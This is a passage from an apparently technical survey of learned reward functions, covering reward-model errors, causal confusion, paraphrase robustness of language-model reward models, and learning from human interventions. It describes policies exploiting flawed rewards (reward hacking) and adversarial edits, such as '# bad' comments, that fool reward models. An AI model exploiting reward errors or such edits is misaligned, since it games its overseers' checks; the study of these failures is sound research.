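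*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a similarly lucky result in small grid worlds. Adding a second goal substantially changed the outputs of a learned reward, but a policy trained on that reward performed almost the same as one trained on the true reward. In a world with an object that destroys goals, though, the learned reward would have led the agent to that object.

### Why a small average error can lead to a large loss

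How much a reward error matters depends on how often the policy visits the states where it occurs. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step in ordinary states and 0 in a few bad states, which make up 1% of the training data. The learned reward is correct in the ordinary states but gives the bad ones 5. Its average error on the training data is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, which looks small.

A policy trained on this reward seeks out the bad states and spends 90% of its time there. The learned reward gives it an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 per step. Its true reward is 0.1 per step, when it could have earned 1 by staying in ordinary states. The average error over the states it visits is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is 90 times the error on the training data.

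A lower training error wouldn't necessarily help. If the bad states made up only 0.01% of the data, the average error would be 0.0005, and the policy would do just as badly as long as it could still reach them.

To see what would guarantee a small loss, let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one. Let π* be the best policy under R and π̂ the best policy under R̂, and let J(π) be a policy's average true reward per step. Then

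$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big|R - \hat R\big| + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big|R - \hat R\big|.$$

This holds because π̂ does at least as well as π* under the learned reward. If π̂ does worse under the true reward, the learned reward must underestimate the return of π*, overestimate that of π̂, or both. The two terms on the right average the error over the states these two policies visit, not over the training data.

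The training error does limit the loss if neither policy visits any state more than C times as often as the state occurs in the training data. The loss is then at most 2C times the training error. In the example C is 90, so the limit is 2 × 90 × 0.05 = 9 per step, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 1.

Talvitie's bound for planning with a learned model is similar. It depends on errors in predicted value over a mixture of starting states, with half the weight on states that the new plan visits. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward-model generalisation gap, which is the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the answers of the policy optimised against it.

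Many papers report a reward model's accuracy, the share of test preferences it gets right. High accuracy is weaker evidence than a small average error, because accuracy depends only on which item in a pair scores higher, not by how much. In the maze, the two models trained on 200 human preferences had almost the same accuracy, but one model's policy ended up nearly twice as far from the goal as the other's.

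### Reward models that learn the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found much larger gaps in three simulated robot tasks. It used 52,326 preferences computed from the true reward, far more than any person would give. That number overstates the variety of the data, since 324 recordings are enough to form that many pairs.

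| Task | Correct on test preferences | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the failing policy trained on it than to the successful policy, so the failures came from a bad reward rather than from inadequate policy training.

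The feeding robot shows how this happens. Its true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but in almost all the recordings the spoon approaches from the front, where that distance is practically the same as the signed difference in position. Both are 10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, and both are 0 at the mouth. When the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 10 but the signed difference is −10. The network had learned to reward a lower signed difference, so it gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the person's head than to one in the person's mouth.

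A model shows causal confusion when it relies on a cue that merely accompanies the real one in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens during reward learning. Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure of the policy. For instance, in a game where the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Tien and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the reward is correct throughout training.

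In the reaching task, the misleading cue was joint speed, which correlated slightly with reward in the recordings. The policy learned to fold the arm and spin it at speeds that were rare in the reward model's training data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. This didn't help in the feeding task, where the reward model used the right input but learned the wrong formula for it.

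Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences, such as scale, that don't affect which policy is best. Rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean preferences on the states used to train the reward models, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited, so choosing between them on the training states would have favored the worse one.

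Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but performance got worse because the policy exploited the learned penalty too. They still think another version might work.

Asking people for reasons looks more promising. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains reward models on preferences with short explanations attached. On a picking task unlike the training tasks, a standard model got 54% of preferences right, barely better than guessing. When a quarter of the training preferences came with reasons, accuracy rose to 78%. Reasons can help when two cues always occur together in the data, because they can state which cue matters, while more preferences of the same kind can't separate the two. However, the 78% is accuracy on pairs, and given the results from Tien and colleagues, we shouldn't assume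 that a good policy will follow.

### Training a new policy on a finished reward

Many systems train the reward model and the policy together. The policy produces behaviour, a person compares samples of it, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. If the policy exploits an error in the reward model, the next comparisons can correct it. So a good final policy doesn't prove that the final reward is good, because earlier versions of the reward also shaped the policy.

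In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the learned reward by itself by freezing it, training a new policy on it from scratch, and scoring that policy with the true reward. In a simulated running task, they kept the number of comparisons the same but trained the original policy for between 1 and 8 million steps. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse.

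McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-trained policy supplies mostly good runs for comparison, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements every new policy starts with. Corrections could have the same weakness if people only correct a system that is already fairly competent.

They looked more closely at a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward by staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely went outside, so the reward model had few labels there, and it gave some of the outside cells unwarranted high rewards. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. When the rewards were averaged over five networks, every new policy in this grid did at least as well as the original.

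A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose 200 unlabelled cells have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error is small, but the largest of the 200 averages about 2.7, and the policy will find that one. Averaging five independent networks cuts this largest error to about 1.2. Independence is plausible here because the networks received each cell as a separate label, with no information about which cells were adjacent. It would probably fail for the feeding robot, where the data favour the signed difference and all five networks could learn the same mistake.

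The experiments are small, and the simulated preferences follow simple true rewards. In another, smaller grid, longer training eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one, as measured by EPIC, but the new policies did not get worse. This can happen when the reward gets worse in states that no good policy needs to visit.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed hand-written reward and use preferences to learn a correction to it. The correction comes from a neural network, so the correction can spread to transitions nobody compared. The preferences are between a policy that exploits the flaw and a reference policy, which is safe but often mediocre.

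Suppose the hand-written reward gives the exploiting run 10 and the reference run 4, and the person prefers the reference. The usual training loss can satisfy this preference by changing the scores to 6.5 and 7.5, respectively. A third run that is better than the reference and has a score of 6 would then rank last, although nobody judged it worse than the others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar error in practice, where the usual loss gave too much reward to the reference policy's poor actions. Their own loss discourages changes to the reward of the preferred run, and to the rewards of any pair the original reward already ranked correctly. In the example, it would lower the exploiting run's score to, say, 3 and leave the other two scores unchanged, so the third run would rank first.

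This works best when the original reward errs by being too generous, so the method relaxes the restriction as more preferences come in. In simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small gridworld, with preferences generated from the true reward, it matched or beat the alternatives. New policies trained on the repaired rewards also reliably performed well, which is the test that McKinney and colleagues recommend. Training for longer than during the repair did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but with insulin dosing it eventually made the policy worse. A reward that passes the retraining test at one level of optimisation can therefore still fail at a higher one.

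## Language-model reward models and reworded answers

For a chatbot, the state is a prompt and a complete answer. A person corrects the system by ranking two answers or editing one, and a reward model learns from the result. The states closest to a judged answer are rewordings that keep its meaning. This makes text convenient for testing generalisation without knowing the true reward, because if one answer is better than another, it should still be better after someone rewords both.

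Suppose a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. "Dolphin and shark" is better than a sentence that lists sharks, whales and dolphins, because the user asked for two. These answers come from *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed test of reward models on reworded text. A reward model that has learned why the short answer is better should also score "Shark and dolphin" above any rewording of the longer list.

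### From a ranking to a score

Most of these reward models are language models with an added output layer that produces a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability, just as Mehta and Losey's formula for corrected segments does. If a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the loss for that pair is

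$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.0 and the rejected one 1.5. The model's probability for the person's choice is σ(−0.5), or 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. If training moves the scores to 2.25 and 0.25, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to one minus the probability, a factor that falls from 0.62 to 0.12.

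The training loss for a pair of answers includes only those two answers, so if a paraphrase of the preferred answer also gains reward, the model has generalised. An answer and its edited version make an especially weak training pair because they are so alike.

### What rewording does to accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They changed the prompts, the answers or both in 28 ways that should not affect the ranking. The table shows the share of pairs that two of these models ranked correctly, before and after some of the changes.

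| Change | Skywork-Reward (8 billion parameters) | InternLM2-Reward (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Translation into Spanish and back, five times | 90% → 75% | 88% → 74% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |
| Swapped layout of the final answer (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
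| "# bad" after each line of the right program, "# good" after each line of the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |
| The other program pasted in after the end of each program | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% |

Guessing would get 50%, so a model at 15% ranks most pairs wrongly. Both changes to programs are meant to mislead the models, and neither affects what the program does when it runs. The paraphrases are a fairer test of everyday generalisation, and on them the two models' accuracy fell by 16 and 8 percentage points.

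Layout explains the mathematics result. In RewardBench, the right answer to a mathematics problem always appears in a box and the wrong one always follows a heading. Swapping the two layouts lowered Skywork-Reward's score by 22 points, so the model had partly been scoring the layout. This is the same kind of mistake as rewarding a spoon behind the person's head, because in both cases the cue worked on all the familiar examples.

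Wu and colleagues used a language model to write the paraphrases and checked only a small number by hand, so some of the lost accuracy may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. But accuracy changes only when a ranking flips, and the scores often moved a lot even when the ranking stayed the same. High accuracy on the original pairs was a poor guide to robustness. Of the seven models that output a score, the most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes.

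Tests with ordinary paraphrases measure how often rewording makes a reward model misrank answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searches for rewordings that cause errors. It takes pairs the reward model ranks correctly and rewrites them for up to 15 rounds, using the model's gradients as a guide. This is closer to how reward models are used, because training a policy on a reward model will also push the policy toward answers the reward model overrates.

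### Training paraphrases to score alike

The obvious remedy is to include paraphrases in the training data. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, using a dataset in which each answer y has a human score s. One simply gives the paraphrase ỹ the same human score as the original, which is relabelling. The other adds a penalty for any gap between the model's two scores:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

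Suppose the human score is 4, and the model gives the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5. Under relabelling, the loss is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. With the penalty and α set to 10, as in the main experiments, the loss is 0.25 + 10 = 10.25, nearly all of it from the gap between the scores for the two wordings.

The penalty worked better than relabelling. The next table compares the penalty with standard training, with results averaged over all the changes that apply to each type of prompt.

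| Type of prompt | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The model with the penalty lost less accuracy in every row, but it also started lower. On safety prompts it was less accurate even after the changes, so its smaller loss there is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that it did worse on these prompts because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

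The penalty helped with changes that look nothing like a paraphrase. For difficult chat prompts, the average loss on all other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss on paraphrases fell only from 6.6 to 6.4. The model may have become less sensitive to surface details of any kind, rather than learning much about paraphrases in particular. That would also explain why it lost some accuracy on the original pairs.

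The penalty also had some practical benefit. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, or when a language model was fine-tuned on such picks, a language-model judge rated the results from the reward model with the penalty better in up to 59% of comparisons.

### Two ways to read a reward from the same language model

Paraphrases cause far more trouble for some reward models than for others, even when the training data and the underlying language model are the same. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two designs. An explicit reward model adds a scoring head, a list of weights u that turns the network's internal representation h of the prompt and answer into a score, r = u·h. An implicit reward model has no such head. Its score is

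$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)},$$

where π is the probability the language model gives the answer now and π_ref is the probability it gave before training. If training triples the probability of an answer and β is 0.1, the reward rises by 0.11. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to fine-tune chatbots, trains this quantity, so the same network serves as both reward model and policy.

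The kernel formula explains why the two designs generalise differently. Razin and colleagues simplify by assuming that the internal representations stay fixed. For the explicit model, a training step on one preference pair then changes the score of another answer, with representation h̄, by

$$\Delta r = \eta\,g\;\bar h\cdot(h^+ - h^-),$$

where η is the step size and g is one minus the probability of the person's choice. Suppose "I agree" has the representation (1, 0.2) and "I disagree" has (0.2, 1). The difference is (0.8, −0.8), so "I agree" gains in proportion to 0.64. A paraphrase such as "That's my view too", at (0.9, 0.3), gains in proportion to 0.48, three quarters as much, without sharing a single word with the original.

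The implicit model's score depends on the specific words in the answer. Suppose a person prefers the one-word answer "Yes" to "No". The network has a separate set of output weights for each word, and training changes only those for "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" may still change, because all the probabilities must add up to 1, but they change by the same factor, so no amount of training affects which of the two scores higher. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such unseen words stays at 50%. The implicit model therefore behaves much like the lookup table with a separate entry for every state.

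The results can be even worse for longer answers. If "agree" and "concur" both fit at the same point in a sentence, making "agree" more likely can make "concur" less likely. A person's preference for the original answer can then lower the reward for a good paraphrase.

This happened in an experiment with statements that a language model had to agree or disagree with. Razin and colleagues wrote four agreeing answers and four disagreeing ones, trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement higher, and then tested them on paraphrases. Both kinds of model ranked all the original answers correctly, but on the paraphrases the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models only about 2% of the time. The researchers trained the whole network, so the effect doesn't depend on fixed representations. Eight stock answers are an extreme case, though, and the gap was much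 smaller with realistic data.

Another possible explanation is that an implicit model's task is harder, because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Results on puzzles that require finding a closed route through every point of a network exactly once count against this. On new puzzles, the implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but produced none.

### New prompts, subjects and languages

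Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on real datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy as the test material moves further from the training data.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat prompts | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
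| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New problems from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Problems from a different dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The translations were into French and Spanish. The second row averages them with English paraphrases, so it doesn't show how much harm the change of language alone did.

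When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models outperformed the explicit models by almost ten points. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The explicit models' 98.8% on a different mathematics dataset warrants some caution, because those problems come from RewardBench, where the layout reveals the right answer.

The last row shows the clearest failure. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model were almost perfect on new problems from the same dataset but little better than guessing on chat and code. Accuracy near the training data is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy on another subject.

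Even within one subject, the prompt can change which answer is best. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs answers in different styles with prompts that suit them. A short, formal definition of armed robbery fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one fits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each set has four answers, and each answer is the right choice for its own prompt, so a reward model can't do well by always favouring one style. Each prompt also comes in three equivalent wordings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got 70% of the pairs right, and an earlier Skywork model got 65%.

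Training reward models on specialised domains doesn't necessarily help elsewhere. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains generative reward models, which write out their judgement, by combining specialists from three domains. On ordinary chat, which was not one of the three, the combined specialists reached 61.0% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for the base model and 58.1% for training on all three domains at once. On pairs of creative-writing answers, training on all three at once did better than combining specialists, at 67.7% compared with 65.0%.

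The relabelling in *MemReward* carried over better. On tasks not used to learn its predictions, policies trained with those predictions when most of the labels were missing came within 0.75 points of policies trained on all the labels. But the labels record whether an answer is correct, which is more likely to carry over between similar questions than a person's taste in writing.

### Preserving what the language model already knows

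If an explicit reward model generalises through its internal representations, it helps to keep them intact. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, point out that a new scoring head starts with random weights, and that training through it can distort representations the language model spent its whole pretraining building. Their remedy keeps the original text-generating output layer next to the scoring head and trains both together:

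$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

In the simplest version, which was also the most reliable, the text loss trains the network to make the preferred answer more probable. The table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 preference pairs. The last two columns are for preference datasets not used in training.

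| Method | Same dataset | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the scoring head only | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Train the whole network | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Combine three such networks | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Train the whole network with the text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The method that leaves the language model's representations unchanged performs worst. This suggests that the existing representations aren't enough to predict preferences and have to change, though not too much.

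Yang and colleagues also trained the ordinary network on ten times as many pairs. That raised its accuracy on HHH-Alignment to 73.4%, still well below the 78.7% the text loss reached with the smaller dataset. On the dataset it was trained on, the extra data helped slightly more than the text loss did. For answers unlike any that people have judged, changing the training method can therefore help more than adding labels.

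A reward model trained with the text loss can still do worse when answers are reworded. Wu and colleagues tested two models called GRM, which is Yang's name for the method, and the models are apparently from the same family. The smaller one's score fell from 90% to 76% on paraphrases, about as much as its competitors' scores. Yang and colleagues did not test networks with more than 10 billion parameters.

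### Rewards from a model's internal features

Training only a small readout on top of a fixed network can work if the network already represents the property being predicted. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) does this for factual accuracy. It uses probes, small networks trained to predict one property from a language model's internal activations. The aim is to get the model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to correct or withdraw its own false claims.

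One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When that estimate is high, the model rereads the claim and keeps, corrects or retracts it. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. These two probes, together with checks on whether the text is readable and relevant, act as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on their scores. Prasad and colleagues call each rewrite an intervention, but no person takes part. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the labels for all four probes by searching the web to check about five million claims.

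The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Training the policy to make fewer of them accounts for 10 percentage points, and fixing or retracting claims accounts for another 13. The largest share, 35 points, came from inserting the rewrites into the answer while the model was still writing it. The model made fewer false claims afterwards because the corrected text was in its context. This did not change its weights or any learned score.

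The untrained model achieved about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted rewrites, so a large part of the improvement didn't depend on training with the learned rewards.

The evidence for the reward probes themselves is better. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 rewrites of each false claim and used the probes to pick one. These picks succeeded almost 15 points more often than picks based on the model's own ratings of its rewrites from 1 to 10. Picks based on the trained policy's activations were about as successful as picks based on the original model's, even though 360 steps of training had pushed the policy to raise its scores. The policy also didn't score well by saying less, since the number of claims per answer stayed at about 63.

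These tests used new prompts on four subjects that had also appeared in training (biography, medicine, law and citations). They show that the rewards held for unseen questions on those subjects, but they didn't test new subjects. Gemini also graded the test answers, so any systematic mistakes in its labels would go unnoticed, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

Many false claims still got through. The monitoring probes detected 56% of the policy's false claims. Of those, the system fixed 22%, correctly retracted 36%, and left 42% unresolved.

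### Where text differs from control

A driving system passes through thousands of states after a correction, but a chatbot's answer is usually scored once, when it is complete. The return then has only one term, so value and reward are the same number and value backup has no effect. A human judgement can affect how other answers are scored only through generalisation or relabelling. Value backup can have an effect if the system scores each step of a solution, because a later step can then provide evidence about an earlier one.

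Relabelling is also safer with text, because we know in advance that a faithful paraphrase deserves the same score as the original. A language model can write thousands of paraphrases. No equally general method alters a camera image of a mountain road while guaranteeing that the correct steering stays the same.

Robots that follow written instructions face both problems. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows a vision-language model a recording of a robot, asks it to score how well the robot followed an instruction, then rewords the instruction. When the wording changed between describing the action and describing the goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched their verdict between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Models trained to score robot behaviour were much more consistent. However, a consistent model can still give every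 wording the same wrong score.

The biggest difference is how people give the feedback. In most preference data, a person compares two finished answers, which the system often wrote for that purpose. Nobody watches the system work or stops it. An unlabeled answer is one that no person has seen, whereas a driver who keeps their hands off the wheel has seen the road and let the car continue.

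## What it means when a person does not intervene

When a driver watches the road and doesn't take the wheel, the training data gain a state with no human label. Some methods treat the driver's inaction as evidence, but people do nothing for many reasons, and each reason implies a different reward.

Suppose the person on the mountain road takes the wheel ten seconds into the drive, after the car has been drifting outwards for two seconds.

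| Why the person did nothing at first | Score for the two seconds of drifting |
|---|---|
| They approved of the driving | As high as for the rest of the drive |
| They disliked it, but taking over was too much trouble | Somewhat lower than for their own driving |
| They reacted slowly | Low for the last half-second or so, high before that |
| They saw the problem and waited for a safe moment to take over | Low for the whole two seconds |
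| They weren't looking | Unknown |

If training counts the drift in those two seconds as approved, the learned reward will generalise and also give a higher score to driving close to the edge on other bends.

Inaction is a particularly poor sign of approval when the robot is bad at its task. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants believed the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed fixed plans. These plans would succeed 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% of the time for the other half.

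The researchers expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. Instead, people tended to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot (p < 0.0001) and to give the better one unnecessary corrections (p = 0.0171). If people behave the same way while a robot is learning, their inaction will be most misleading at the start, when the robot makes the most mistakes.

### Approval until shortly before the takeover

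Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which treats inaction as approval except just before a takeover. It learns a cost Q(s,a) for each action in each state, and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. The record of a drive supplies three kinds of constraint on that cost:

$$\begin{aligned} Q(s,a) &\le B && \text{while the person lets the robot drive,}\\ Q(s,a) &> B && \text{in the last steps before the takeover,}\\ Q(s,a) &< Q(s,a') && \text{for the person's action } a \text{ and any other action } a'. \end{aligned}$$

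B is a fixed threshold, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. For each constraint, the training penalty is the amount by which the cost misses it. If an action the person let pass has a cost of 0.4, training pushes the cost down until it reaches 0, where the penalty disappears. Inaction therefore means only that the person found the action good enough, whether they approved of it or merely tolerated it, and some other action may still have a much lower cost.

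The designer has to decide how many steps before the takeover count as bad. In the driving experiments it was 15, so if the person took over at step 60, steps 1 to 45 counted as good enough and steps 46 to 60 as bad. The car planned 15 steps ahead, about three metres, and Spencer and colleagues reasoned that it had usually been planning a mistake for that long before it got into trouble. Human reaction time was usually much shorter than 15 steps. But if someone deliberately waits 30 steps before taking over, half of the bad steps will be labelled good enough.

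Spencer and colleagues call Q an action-value function, but the labels determine it directly, without value backup. EIL extends a takeover's effect to neighbouring moments by relabelling them, and to other places by generalisation. In the experiments, Q was a weighted sum of named features, like the rewards that people correct by pushing a robot arm. These included the path's curvature and the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a label from one corner changed Q for similar actions everywhere.

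If the first two constraints are removed, EIL becomes HG-DAgger, an existing method that only copies the person's corrective actions. Comparing the two therefore shows what the steps without corrections contribute. The researchers rated each method's actions on a fixed set of states in simulation, where they had chosen the true cost. EIL learned better actions than HG-DAgger from the same number of expert actions.

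How much the car learned depended on how readily the simulated expert stepped in. It learned very little from an expert who tolerated almost everything. If the expert stepped in at almost any deviation, they had to supply many more actions and kept the car out of situations it could have learned from. An intermediate threshold for stepping in worked best.

EIL's advantage was less clear with a real person and a one-tenth-scale car. EIL learned to take a right-hand turn without collisions after 311 steps of human control, while HG-DAgger needed only 223. But after 24 rounds of training, EIL steered more smoothly, with a jerkiness of 0.0135 compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the person. Spencer and colleagues think this is because HG-DAgger learned mostly from sudden swerves back to safety, while EIL also learned from the calm driving in which the person did not intervene. They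 also prove that a policy can copy recoveries almost as well as possible and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

The smoother driving suggests that inaction carried useful information. But the car trained and drove at the same corner, so the result doesn't show whether the approval carried over correctly to other corners.

EIL also assumes that the person takes over as soon as the driving stops being good enough. A conference reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' EIL paper doubted that this would hold with real people, who are inconsistent, can't pay attention constantly, and may change their minds about what is good enough as the robot improves.

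### Tolerance as a threshold

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat the decision to intervene as a matter of probability. Let a be the action the person would take in state s, and let π̂ be the person's mental model of the robot, meaning what they expect it to do. The probability that they intervene is

$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s,a) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big).$$

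Here Q is the value of an action, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and c is the effort of intervening. Suppose the person's own steering has a value of 5, they expect the car's steering to have a value of 4, and c is 2. They intervene with probability Φ(−1), or 16%. If they expect the car's steering to have a value of 1 instead, the probability rises to 98%. The car's actual steering doesn't appear in the formula because the person has to decide before seeing it.

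The effort of intervening, c, determines how much we can learn from inaction. If c is 0, a person does nothing 50% of the time when their own action would be no better than the one they expect from the robot, and 16% of the time when it would be better by 1, so inaction suggests that the robot's expected action was about as good as theirs. If c is 2, these figures are 98% and 84%, so we learn very little from inaction.

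Whether a person intervenes also depends on what is at stake. A summary of the work for USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, describes a robot moving quickly towards a glass on a countertop. Most people would intervene if the glass was full of water, but they might not if it was empty. The two scenes may look almost the same to the robot, and the motion may be identical, but allowing it with an empty glass doesn't mean approving of it with a full one. The summary also claims that not intervening means the robot's actions were "already good enough". The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that the person probably didn't expect intervening to be worth the effort.

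MILE doesn't learn Q or a reward model. It assumes that a person is more likely to choose actions with higher values, and that the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. This lets Korkmaz and Bıyık replace Q with a policy and train it together with the mental model. Half of the training loss depends on whether the person intervened at each step, and the other half on the actions they took when they intervened. Both networks generalise to other states through their inputs, which on the real robot were camera images and the gripper's position.

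Training can fit a step where the person did nothing in two ways. It can change the policy to agree more with what the person expected the robot to do, or it can change the mental model so that it predicts the person expected something better. To give the mental model a reasonable starting point, Korkmaz and Bıyık first train it on three recordings of the robot that they also show to the person.

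In the real-robot experiment, an arm had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. A person supervised it for six rounds of three attempts each. After four rounds, or 12 attempts, the policy succeeded 80% of the time, while three other methods that learn from interventions improved little. All four methods started from a policy that had been trained on 120 human demonstrations but couldn't complete the task, so people contributed much more than the 12 supervised attempts. The success rate also doesn't show how the policy changed at the steps where the person did nothing.

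Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the intervention model more directly with ten people, who intervened at 30–40% of steps. The model predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural classifier or always guessing "no intervention". But the researchers choose c by hand for each task. With the real-robot settings, the model gives a 24% chance of intervention even when the person's action is no better than the one they expect from the robot.

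They also acknowledge that the model assumes people know what the robot will do, and that it considers only the current state. Someone who sees a mistake coming but waits to intervene until the robot has failed in a recoverable way will seem not to mind until then.

### Reacting to the moment or to the trend

People seem to consider more than the current moment when deciding whether to intervene. *Q-OIL* recorded eight people supervising simulated robots on three tasks, about 200,000 steps, and scored every step with a value function from a well-trained policy. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action was about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. The recent trend in value distinguished the two cases much better, because people tended to step in after the value had stopped rising or started to fall.

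On held-out data, a rule based on recent progress identified 61% of the interventions, while a rule based on the current action identified 45%. But only 17.5% of the steps that the progress rule flagged were interventions, compared with 11% for the action rule. Stalled progress is therefore a better predictor of intervention than a bad action, but people usually don't intervene even when progress has stalled.

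These results count against interpreting each step without an intervention separately, as MILE does. They don't refute MILE's formula, because *Q-OIL* measured the robot's actual actions, while the formula depends on what the person expected the robot to do. The person could base that expectation on the last few seconds. In simulation, MILE's networks received the current time step and the previous three, whereas *Q-OIL* considered trends over as many as 32.

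Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, also conclude that people judge the robot's past motion. They trained a network to predict when people would correct the shape-sorting arm. It predicted better when given seven measurements of the arm's motion over time than when given a single measurement of path efficiency. But both versions had information about past motion, so the comparison is better evidence that people notice several aspects of the motion than that they remember them.

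The same study used timing to infer what the person wanted. If the arm is heading for the red hole and the person lets it continue, red becomes more likely to be the right hole. The guesses were better when they combined this evidence with where the person first took hold of the arm and which way they moved it than when they used either source alone, as long as the correction began within the first 90% of the planned path. When later corrections were included, adding timing made the guesses worse than using position and direction alone. Many participants had waited until the end to intervene, and by then they were often holding the arm close to the right hole.

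### Learning from the seconds before a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald use what happened before and after an intervention to learn how people value the robot's behaviour. Their data come from the shape-sorting task, where 120 people gave 3,585 corrections over 7,435 trials. They used the 876 corrections that began within the first 90% of the planned path, because later ones leave too little motion to compare. They randomly assigned 60% of these to training, 10% to validation and 30% to testing.

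This selection removes many of the cases in which people waited longest. It also removes every trial in which nobody intervened, so we can't learn from the study what it means when a person lets the robot finish.

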